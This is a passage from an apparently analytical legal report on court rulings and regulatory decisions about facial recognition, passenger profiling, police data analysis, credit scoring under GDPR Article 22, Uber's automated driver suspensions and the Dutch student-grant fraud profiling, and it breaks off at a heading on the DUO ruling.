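The claimants expressly did not raise proportionality, the obvious alternative, perhaps partly because the Welsh ruling had treated the effect on each passer-by as negligible. They did not invoke the equality duty either. Their lawyer suggested that the policy might lead to more cameras in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live, but the High Court considered the point too undeveloped to affect the result. The judges accepted, however, that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the legality test.

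Another open question is how intrusive live facial recognition is. British judges require more precise rules for more intrusive methods, so the answer affects how hard the legality test is to pass. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that joined the case, argued for a stricter approach than in 2020. The judges saw no significant change in the technology and still considered it more intrusive than ordinary police photographs but less intrusive than storing DNA and fingerprints.

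They did not mention the Strasbourg ruling against Russia, which treated live facial recognition as particularly intrusive. That ruling could be distinguished because the Russian police were pursuing a man over a peaceful protest, whereas the London policy requires officers to consider whether cameras might deter people from demonstrating. Even so, a later claimant could reasonably ask why live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification in Strasbourg but ranks only in the middle of the scale in London.

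The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon in south London. On the day of the judgment, Big Brother Watch announced that Thompson was seeking to appeal.

### More scanning under clearer rules

In the eight months after the new policy took effect, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 1.7 million people in 130 deployments. Based on the figures before the High Court, an average deployment scanned about 13,000 people and found around nine people on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch counts 4.2 million faces scanned in 2025.

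False alerts are rare. Between January and early September 2024, there was one for every 33,435 faces. There were none among the 453 alerts in the rest of that year, and 12 in roughly the first nine months of 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. The policy may explain little of this, since the police had raised the threshold two months before it took effect. The judges who first heard the Welsh case had held that the law need not specify such settings, and the two gaps that later made the Welsh policies unlawful concerned other matters. The legality test therefore leaves the police free to change the threshold, which directly affects how often they stop the wrong person.

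The Metropolitan Police commissioned the laboratory's study, completed in 2023, which found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. The Court of Appeal had hoped every force would make this kind of check. However, the reported tests used watchlists of up to 10,000 people, and London's are now longer.

### The government's plan for a statute

On 4 November 2026, about six months after the police won in court, the government announced that it would legislate anyway. It had begun consulting the public in December 2025, before the hearing, so the plan was not a response to the judgment. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute with specific powers and duties, and an independent oversight body. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gives more detail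 and describes the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system". The new body could seek an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. Any technology the police used would need independent testing for bias, and shops and other businesses would have their own code.

The government also wants the law to allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. In 2019, Bridges had asked for a stricter standard, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought would be there. The British courts never required that standard for passing the legality test. On this point and on independent enforcement, the planned statute would give people more protection than they have won through human rights litigation.

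It would also make facial recognition easier to expand. The Home Office wants the framework to support police adoption of new surveillance technologies, and the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition in England and Wales. The government cites a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon that led to 173 arrests in six months, while crime there fell 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas, that fall is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime.

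### Discipline or better paperwork

Applied to the three judgments, the four questions give these answers:

| | South Wales, 2020 | Moscow, 2023 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which right did the work? | Privacy, through the legality test, with help from data protection law and the equality duty | Privacy, through proportionality, and freedom of expression | None, because the claim failed |
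| What changed? | The force needed clearer rules and a proper check for bias | Russia had to pay compensation | The police had already rewritten their policy |
| What stayed as it was? | The power to scan crowds | The camera network | The power to scan crowds |
| Did anyone need a technology-specific law? | No, a published policy could be enough | Not to win the case | No, though the government plans a statute |

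On one reading of the British cases, the legality test constrains the police. In South Wales, an officer could add anyone of interest to a watchlist and take the cameras to any event. In London, officers now have to fit each deployment into a permitted purpose and record their reasons, so a judge can check their decisions. People whom the police might once have listed for knowing a suspect are better off.

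On the other reading, the police have responded to the test by writing better policies for the same practice. The number of people scanned has grown enormously since the Welsh case, and London's watchlists are about 20 times as long as the longest Welsh ones. The High Court also had evidence suggesting that the police had used identical watchlists at different places, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that ties the list to the location. The court treated this as a question about how officers apply the policy and did not resolve it.

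The second reading better fits the experience of passers-by. The legality test has given the police reasons to be more careful about whom they look for, but it has not limited how many other people they scan. Only a proportionality test could do that, and the only British appellate ruling on proportionality concerned two short deployments in Cardiff. Nobody has yet asked British judges to decide whether a policy of scanning millions of people a year is proportionate.

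## Profiling air passengers and mining police files

In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that governments may check everyone who flies into or out of the EU, but not with software that rewrites its own criteria. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court limited how the police may analyse their own files by computer. The rulings on SyRI and British facial recognition criticised only the rules around each system, while these two judgments also restrict what the software may do.

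### How governments screen passengers

The EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record Directive requires airlines to send booking data to a national passenger information unit. The data include itineraries, contact and payment details, and baggage information. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian statute implementing the Directive, and Belgium's constitutional court referred the case to the CJEU.

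The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) describes two stages. Software first compares each booking with databases or with "pre-determined criteria", features that might point to terrorism or serious crime. If there is a match, an official reviews the case individually before passing the name to the police or another authority. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), a legal analysis of the judgment, gives examples of possible criteria: a travel agency that traffickers use, an oddly inconvenient route, or baggage that does not fit the itinerary.

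### Why most hits can be innocent

Even accurate software produces mostly false hits when the people it is looking for are rare. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* imagines a city of one million people, 100 of them terrorists, and a system that is wrong about 1 per cent of the time:

- Of the 100 terrorists, the system flags 99.
- Of the 999,900 other people, it flags 1 per cent, or 9,999.
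- It therefore flags 10,098 people, and just under 1 per cent of them are terrorists.

For even half the hits to be correct, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 1.5 million of the roughly 153 million passengers whose data Germany processed in 2024.

Actual German results are better than that, but they come from the easier task of finding people already in police files. According to a paper published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, comparing those passengers with police databases produced 207,409 hits, and officials passed on about 90,000 after review. An earlier Bundestag paper reported that they had passed on 87,845 of 441,608 hits in 2022. Most hits therefore failed the human check in both years. heise online's *BKA* counts 1,525 arrests in 2024. These figures do not show how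 often the criteria, which are meant to find unknown suspects, pick out the wrong person.

The judges acknowledged a "fairly substantial" number of false positives. They still considered the system suitable for fighting serious crime, because it had identified some dangerous passengers and officials reviewed every hit. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the judges never said how many false positives would be too many. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* adds that the judges overlooked automation bias, the tendency of human reviewers to defer to a computer.

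### Why self-learning software is excluded

The judges upheld the Directive but, where its wording was vague, read it narrowly enough to comply with the EU Charter. For example, the Directive lets units search "relevant databases", which the judges limited to lists of people and objects that the authorities are looking for. On a broader reading, agencies could have mined intelligence files to build a detailed profile of someone merely because she had booked a flight.

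The CJEU held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out machine learning that can change how it assesses passengers, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. For example, if officials decide that a last-minute booking scores two points and unusual baggage scores three, those criteria are pre-determined. The ruling would bar a self-learning system from working out from past flights that baggage deserves five points and applying that weight to the next flight before anyone has approved it.

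The judges' second reason was due process. If the software was opaque, it might be impossible to understand why it had flagged someone. The official reviewing the hit would have little to check, and the passenger could not effectively argue in court that the result was discriminatory. This could therefore deprive people of the effective judicial remedy that Article 47 of the Charter guarantees. SyRI was opaque because the Dutch government chose to keep its model secret, and a government can reverse that choice, but disclosure may not help if nobody can explain how a program reached its result.

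The scope of the exclusion is less clear. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, describes the passage as aimed at limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria. Read literally, the passage covers only systems that can change the criteria without human review. A unit could arguably train a model on old bookings, have officials examine the criteria it suggests, and then keep those criteria fixed. But the argument about remedies would also count against a fixed model if nobody could explain its hits.

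### Safeguards against discrimination

The Directive already prohibited criteria based on race, religion, political opinions and several other characteristics. The judges held that the prohibition also covers indirect discrimination, and they did not mention the usual defence that a neutral criterion is justified.

They also set out detailed duties:

- The criteria must target people who might reasonably be under suspicion, and must take account of facts in a passenger's favour.
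- Units must review the criteria regularly, partly to reduce false positives.
- Officials need clear and objective standards for checking hits, and must not pass on a hit if they have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
- A data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases.
- The person concerned must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to sue. The authorities need not show her the criteria themselves at that stage.
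- If she does sue, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. So must she, unless state security is at risk.

The last two duties come close to a right to see one's risk score, which the Dutch court left undecided. A passenger can rely on them only if she knows the software flagged her. According to the Verfassungsblog comment, the judgment implies a duty to notify people after a verified match, though neither the Directive nor most national laws expressly contained one.

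The campaign group EDRi stressed in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that the judges had accepted the screening of all passengers between the EU and other countries. They did so because exempting some groups would let dangerous people avoid the checks. They ruled that a government may screen all flights within the EU only for a limited time, in response to a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and otherwise must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. Germany processed 424 million passenger records in 2022 and 548 million in 2024, and it still compares them with patterns meant to reveal suspicious journeys.

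### How German judges derived a right over data

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, does not mention personal data. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 2 protects the free development of one's personality. Judges derived a general right of personality from these two articles. In 1983, in a case about the national census, the constitutional court derived from that right a right to informational self-determination, which is a person's authority to decide in principle how others use data about her. The judges reasoned that computers could store and combine personal data almost without limit, and that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may hesitate to use their freedoms, such as the freedom to attend a meeting.

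The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023) applied this derived right to police software in two German states. Hesse had bought Gotham from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. The state parliament gave it a legal basis the following year. By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The software linked previously separate databases, including a case management system with data on witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in that system counted as uninvolved. Hamburg had passed a similar law but never used it. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German organisation that litigates for civil rights, organised the complaints against both laws.

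The judges identified two intrusions. The police were using data for purposes beyond the one they had collected it for, and the analysis could produce new knowledge about people. The principle of purpose limitation dates from a time when officers compared files largely by hand, which limited what they could learn. Software removes that limit and can assemble a profile of a person's movements, habits and relationships.

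### Data, method and danger

The German court held that the severity of the intrusion depends mainly on which data the police may use and what the software may do with them. If an officer enters a suspect's name and the program lists matching records, the intrusion is fairly small. The intrusion is greater if the program looks for statistical oddities across everyone's files without a search term, and is particularly serious if it rates how dangerous individuals are. Using data on witnesses or from phone surveillance also makes the intrusion worse, while strict deletion periods or a ban on biometric data reduce it.

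The more severe the intrusion, the better the reason the police need:

| Intrusion | When the police may analyse the data |
|---|---|
| No more insight than officers could realistically gain by hand, only more slowly | When the use fits the rules on purpose limitation |
| Less serious | To avert an identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or to protect particularly weighty interests before such a danger exists |
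| Serious | Only to avert an identifiable danger to particularly weighty interests |

Particularly weighty interests include life, bodily safety, liberty and the security of the state. A danger is identifiable when specific facts indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. General experience that burglars tend to reoffend is not enough to establish such a danger.

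The laws in Hesse and Hamburg placed almost no limits on data or methods, so the strictest standard applied. Both let the police analyse data in "justified individual cases" to prevent listed serious crimes, a much weaker condition than an identifiable danger. The two governments argued that practice was narrower and that the technology could not do everything the law allowed, but the judges replied that they had to assess what the law permitted. Hamburg's parliament had tried to exclude self-learning software by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the judges saw no significant difference between the terms.

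If a state wants its police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, its parliament must limit the data and methods by statute and expressly exclude self-learning systems. Once there is such a danger, the police may use self-learning systems, but only with special procedural safeguards. This restriction is weaker than the one on passenger screening because a state can keep more powerful software if it accepts a higher threshold for its use.

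The judges declared Hamburg's provision void. They let Hesse continue under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest, so that it could pass a new law. Officers had to justify each analysis in writing and could not use data from phone surveillance or undercover investigators, among other sources. The ruling concerned the power used in about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases. In the other 2,000, the police used a separate power to avert a danger, and that power remained in force. The judges did not decide whether either law had adequate safeguards for AI, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail.

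### More laws, and more complaints

On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would seek a legal basis for the state's new analysis system, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of federal and state legislation after the ruling. He counts the judgment among nearly three dozen on the security authorities' information powers, in which the court typically demanded improvements without rejecting the power altogether. According to Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, police in several states were using automated analysis by the end of August 2026, and bills would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach objects that the bills leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

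Critics also doubt that the new laws comply with the judgment. The court had explained at length how a parliament could make the analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which data to include. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of that advice. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, considers the laws unconstitutional even before anyone runs a search, because they let the police merge data on suspects, victims and witnesses into a permanent pool but set no time limits or conditions for storage. Hesse's minister had told the court that regular synchronisation with the source databases ensured that deletion deadlines were met. That may meet part of the objection in practice, but in 2023 the judges refused to rely on a practice that the statute did not require.

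Complaints against two of the new laws were pending before the constitutional court in September 2026. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that these tools will usually count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act and that the constitutional limits on them remain unsettled in many respects.

### Where the precise limits came from

The Charter's article on privacy is one sentence about private and family life, home and communications, and the German articles on dignity and personality are just as general. Yet judges used these texts to decide whether a program that profiles air passengers may change the weight of a criterion, and when officers may search police files without starting from a name.

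In the passenger case, much of that precision came from the Directive. The judges were interpreting its word "pre-determined", which does not bind a tax office that uses self-learning software. If the EU deleted the word, governments would still face the argument about effective remedies, but the judges made that argument more cautiously, saying that opaque software "may" deprive people of a remedy. The German judges derived their scale from the constitution and their own earlier rulings, so it applies to any police analysis law in Germany. However, it is mostly a guide for parliaments writing such laws, and they can still pass another law that fails to meet it.

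### The four questions

The EU case relied mainly on the rights to privacy and data protection, with support from the rights to non-discrimination and an effective remedy. The German case relied on the right to informational self-determination, applied through proportionality.

Passenger information units may not use self-learning criteria or mine unrelated databases, and governments need a specific reason to screen flights within the EU. In Germany, the state of Hesse had to restrict its analysis of police files immediately and write a new law. Hamburg lost its power to conduct such analysis, which it had never used.

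Governments still screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU. German police can still link their files, and more forces are acquiring that ability.

Neither case required a new right or treaty. The German complainants won without a technology-specific law, although Hesse and Hamburg needed new statutes to go on analysing data at such an early stage. The ban on self-learning criteria in passenger screening did depend on such a law, because the judges based it on the wording of the Directive that the Ligue des droits humains wanted them to strike down.

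## Credit scores, suspended drivers and the European rule on automated decisions

The ban on self-learning software in passenger screening binds only governments. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is broader, restricting automated decisions by companies as well as public authorities. EU judges have applied it to a German credit bureau, and the Dutch data protection authority relied on it in August 2026 when it fined Uber €825 million. These are the toughest limits on private companies in the cases so far, but they come from a statutory rule written specifically for automated decisions.

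### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only when three conditions are all met:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's reliability, health or performance at work.
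3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The Regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result without reading it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites 2017 guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities required meaningful human involvement, "not a token review".

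The rule has three exceptions. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person state her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin.

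Other articles of the Regulation entitle people to be told that a decision is automated and how it may affect them, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### A rule older than the Charter

The idea began in France, where, according to Rijo, a data protection law of January 1978 barred judges from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive turned this into a general right not to be subject to automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the Directive in May 2018, kept the rule as Article 22 and explicitly mentioned profiling.

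The rule is therefore older than the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU institutions proclaimed in 2000. The Charter's article on data protection gives people a right of access to data collected about them, but it does not mention automated decisions. The Regulation's purpose links it to the Charter. According to the CJEU, that purpose is to protect the fundamental right to data protection and to set out people's rights in detail.

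### When a score counts as the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt by assigning that person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that he or she will behave as the group did.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. The company told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights because it regarded them as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The invented city made much the same argument when it said its score only selected people for a visit. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint,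 and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

The result was the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. It was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The judges took the three conditions in turn:

- **Decision.** The Regulation does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" with significant effects on a person. The judges considered this broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
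- **Automation.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling.
- **Effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

They concluded that a credit bureau takes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges also explained that if only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ would have had no way to enforce her right to an explanation. SCHUFA knew how the score had been calculated but would not have had to explain it, because it had not decided anything. The bank might have had to explain the score, but a bank generally does not know how the bureau calculates it.

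The judgment did not ban credit scoring, but it established that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis for an exception, a German statute on scoring, and seriously doubted that it was adequate, partly because it regulated how companies use scores and not how bureaus produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. SCHUFA was thus in a similar position to an authority facing the legality test, because it could continue if an adequate law authorised what it did.

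It remains unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a credit score for the score itself to count as the decision. If a bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain level, the score plainly counts. If loan officers at another bank look at payslips and approve 40 of every 100 such applicants, the credit bureau can argue that its score is only one factor among several. A bureau's duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores, which an applicant can rarely find out.

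### What a refused customer is entitled to know

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret.

CK won in October 2019. The agency had told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the court held that this was not enough. The agency then provided nothing further, but the Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. The information may also have been false, since the score the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit, yet she had lost the phone contract because of its actual assessment.

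CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert said she would need her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give CK a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

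In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU took a different approach, based on what the information is for. A person has a right to contest an automated decision, and she cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The court therefore held that "meaningful information about the logic involved" means an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Regulation's preamble mentions a right to an explanation, but its articles do not. The right is a derived one, though the court derived it from a statute rather than a constitution.

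To satisfy this right, the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation qualifies. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The customer must be able to tell which of her data the company used. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

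For example, an agency might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can contest the decision by correcting a wrong date or arguing that a recent move is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. But this kind of explanation does little to expose indirect discrimination, because she learns only about her own case and cannot tell whether the system gives women or immigrants lower scores.

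The judges ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. They also held that the Regulation does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In SyRI, by contrast, the Dutch state did not show its risk model even to the court hearing the case.

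By the time of this ruling, CK had waited more than five years since her first victory. Even a perfect explanation would not oblige the operator to give her a phone contract. But other rulings have followed. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculates individual scores.

### Uber's suspended drivers

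The Dutch data protection authority announced its fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

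Uber's software flagged drivers as suspicious for, among other things, taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the regulator's decision.

The Dutch authority found that no human being had taken part in these decisions. CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked with it on the case and refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The effect on drivers was significant because they could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

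The investigation began after the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. PPC Land notes that the Dutch authority has not published how many drivers the software suspended in total. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five calendar years and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud.

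Uber also disputes the central finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Article 22 did not apply to the permanent deactivations if employees really reviewed them, and a very short suspension might not affect a driver significantly enough for the article to apply. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said that it had "discontinued" the policies years ago. The European Data Protection Board confirms that the violations have stopped.

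Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled on the fine. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of the company's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. Reuters describes it as the second-largest under the Regulation so far, but adds that European fines on technology companies often shrink or disappear after years of appeals. The fine does not compensate drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

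Even if the fine stands, Uber can remove drivers whose ratings are low, as long as a person makes the decision. Article 22 does not require the ratings to be fair, and passengers may mark drivers down for a foreign accent or a traffic jam. How well the rule protects drivers therefore depends on the quality of the human review. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority wrote that reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it.

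### Whether this is existing human rights law

The cases depended on rules about automated decisions. Without those rules, OQ and CK could still have demanded their personal data under the Regulation's general right of access, which the CJEU confirmed covers the score, but they would have had a much weaker claim to the reasoning behind the score. The Uber drivers would have had no right under the Regulation to a human decision.

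Article 22 still arguably counts as part of existing human rights law. The EU adopted the Regulation to give effect to a fundamental right, and governments have a positive obligation under human rights law to protect people from companies, which they normally meet by passing statutes. Fundamental rights also influenced the result in the Austrian case. The judges used proportionality to weigh trade secrets against access, drew on an earlier ruling about the Charter right to an effective remedy, and held that Austria's parliament could not settle the conflict in favour of companies.

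The rule's age supports the same conclusion. Legislators adopted it decades before banks and ride-hailing companies began to use machine learning, and it needed no amendment to cover them. It also applied without the EU's AI Act, which became law after the events in all three cases.

However, the Charter's article on data protection contains no ban on automated decisions, and the CJEU did not hold that it implies one. The judges decided the SCHUFA case without citing the Charter. They relied on the word "decision", the Regulation's preamble and the purpose of its Article 22. The Regulation, not the Charter, binds SCHUFA and Uber directly.

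Britain kept Article 22 in its own law after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026. Rijo explains that British law now permits significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data. Britain is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Convention's right to privacy did not stop Parliament from relaxing the rule. A British court could still find that a particular automated decision violates the Convention, but a claimant could no longer rely on a general prohibition.

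Older laws can restrain companies without any rule on automation. A Finnish tribunal found, under equality law, that the credit company Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against a man whose score was lower partly because of his sex, age, language and place of residence. But equality law, too, applies to companies through statutes, and it would not have helped a driver whom Uber's software suspended for a reason unrelated to any protected characteristic.

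The case against counting the prohibition in Article 22 as existing human rights law is stronger, because the article is an ordinary statutory rule about a technology, even if an old one. The right to an explanation has a firmer basis in fundamental rights, because the Charter guarantees people access to their data and an explanation can be seen as part of meaningful access. The EU therefore needed a technology-specific statute to restrain these companies, but not a new human right or treaty. Campaigners for an international right to a human decision want a similar rule that ordinary legislation could not override.

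### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The right in Article 22 is statutory, so legislators can weaken it by amending the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. PPC Land describes the change as turning an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

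The Commission's text would also make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract. A bank customer can currently argue that an automated refusal was not necessary for her loan contract, because a loan officer could have assessed her application. Under the proposal, the bank could fully automate the decision even if a loan officer could have made it.

National governments seem to have been less keen on changing the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped those changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their common position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they must now negotiate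 with the European Parliament. The early draft is therefore not a reliable guide to the final law.

The Regulation is much easier to change than a fundamental right in the Charter. The Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can amend the Regulation, while an amendment to the Charter would need the consent of every member state. If the EU abolished people's right to access their personal data, the CJEU could strike down the change as a violation of the Charter. It is much less certain that the court could do the same if the EU merely allowed more decisions to be made without a human being.

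## Discrimination in student grant checks and job advertising

Article 22 can require a person to review a decision, but it does not require the data behind the decision to treat groups equally. Equality law addresses that problem, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. In October 2024 a Dutch court relied on equality law to exclude the evidence against a student. A risk score that contained no information about ethnicity had helped select the student for a home visit.

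### How neutral data can sort people by origin

Suppose an agency pays a higher grant to 10,000 students who say they live away from their parents. Of these, 2,000 have a migration background, meaning that they or a parent was born abroad. To find students who secretly live at home, the agency's software flags everyone at a vocational college. If 1,200 of the 2,000 attend vocational colleges (60 per cent), but 2,400 of the other 8,000 do (30 per cent), the software flags students with a migration background twice as often as other students.

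The agency then narrows the list to students registered within two kilometres of their parents. Suppose half of the 1,200 students with a migration background live that close, but only a quarter of the 2,400 others. The final list contains 600 students from each group. That is 30 per cent of all students with a migration background and 7.5 per cent of the others, so two neutral criteria have made the first group four times as likely to be selected.

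Lawyers call this proxy discrimination. Deleting ethnicity from the database does not prevent it, and makes the gap harder for the agency to see. Dutch ministers acknowledged the risk in written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. They wrote that unequal opportunities in education leave some groups over-represented in certain types of education, so using type of education as a risk indicator calls for great restraint.

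Judges were dealing with proxies long before machine learning. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2012 ruling on Spanish pensions, in which the Court of Justice of the EU found that treating part-time workers differently was indirect discrimination against women, because more than 80 per cent of part-timers were women.

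### How the Dutch agency chose students to visit

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, used a similar profile from 2012 to June 2023. Students who lived away from their parents received about €200 a month more than those at home, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, describes four steps:

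1. Software gave each student points for age, type of education and distance from the parental home, and put the student in one of six risk categories.
2. DUO staff went through the list, looked at each student's living situation and decided whom to visit.
3. An outside firm visited the home or made enquiries in the neighbourhood, and sent DUO a report.
4. DUO decided whether the student was entitled to the higher grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could impose a fine.

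The software gave more points to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. It scored more than 350,000 people without using machine learning.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, later compared the results with data on students' origins. The software had labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's staff had then selected them for a home visit six times as often. Human involvement, which Article 22 treats as a safeguard, had widened the gap.

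The audit found no sign that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. The ministry suggests that their instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from visits. Staff treated living with a brother or an aunt as a possible sign of fraud, although these students were legally entitled to the higher grant.

### Who found the fault, and how late

Journalists from the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and the broadcast programme NOS op 3 exposed the pattern in June 2023, more than ten years after the checks began. DUO said it had never received such warnings before, but Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports that two lawyers had raised their suspicions in 2020 and 2021, and that a student with a Turkish background had filed an official complaint in 2021. Inspectors had allegedly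 told the aunt he lived with that they "often see fraud among people with your background".

The first warning dates back to 2010, when, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was already known that staff mainly selected students for checks whose names did not sound Dutch. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer (2024), the MP Ergin asked the minister what was "indirect" about that. The question was fair, because selecting people by surname is much closer to direct discrimination than scoring them by distance.

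The minister stopped the profiling as soon as the journalists published, and DUO switched to checking a random sample. The accounting firm PwC then investigated. It had no data on individual students' origins, so it compared neighbourhoods and concluded that DUO had probably checked applicants from areas with many migrant residents more often than the risk profile would explain. The government apologised in March 2024. Firm figures became available only that May, after Statistics Netherlands supplied the data for the audit. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) describes the earlier work as relying on surnames and estimates.

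### The court's ruling and the repayments

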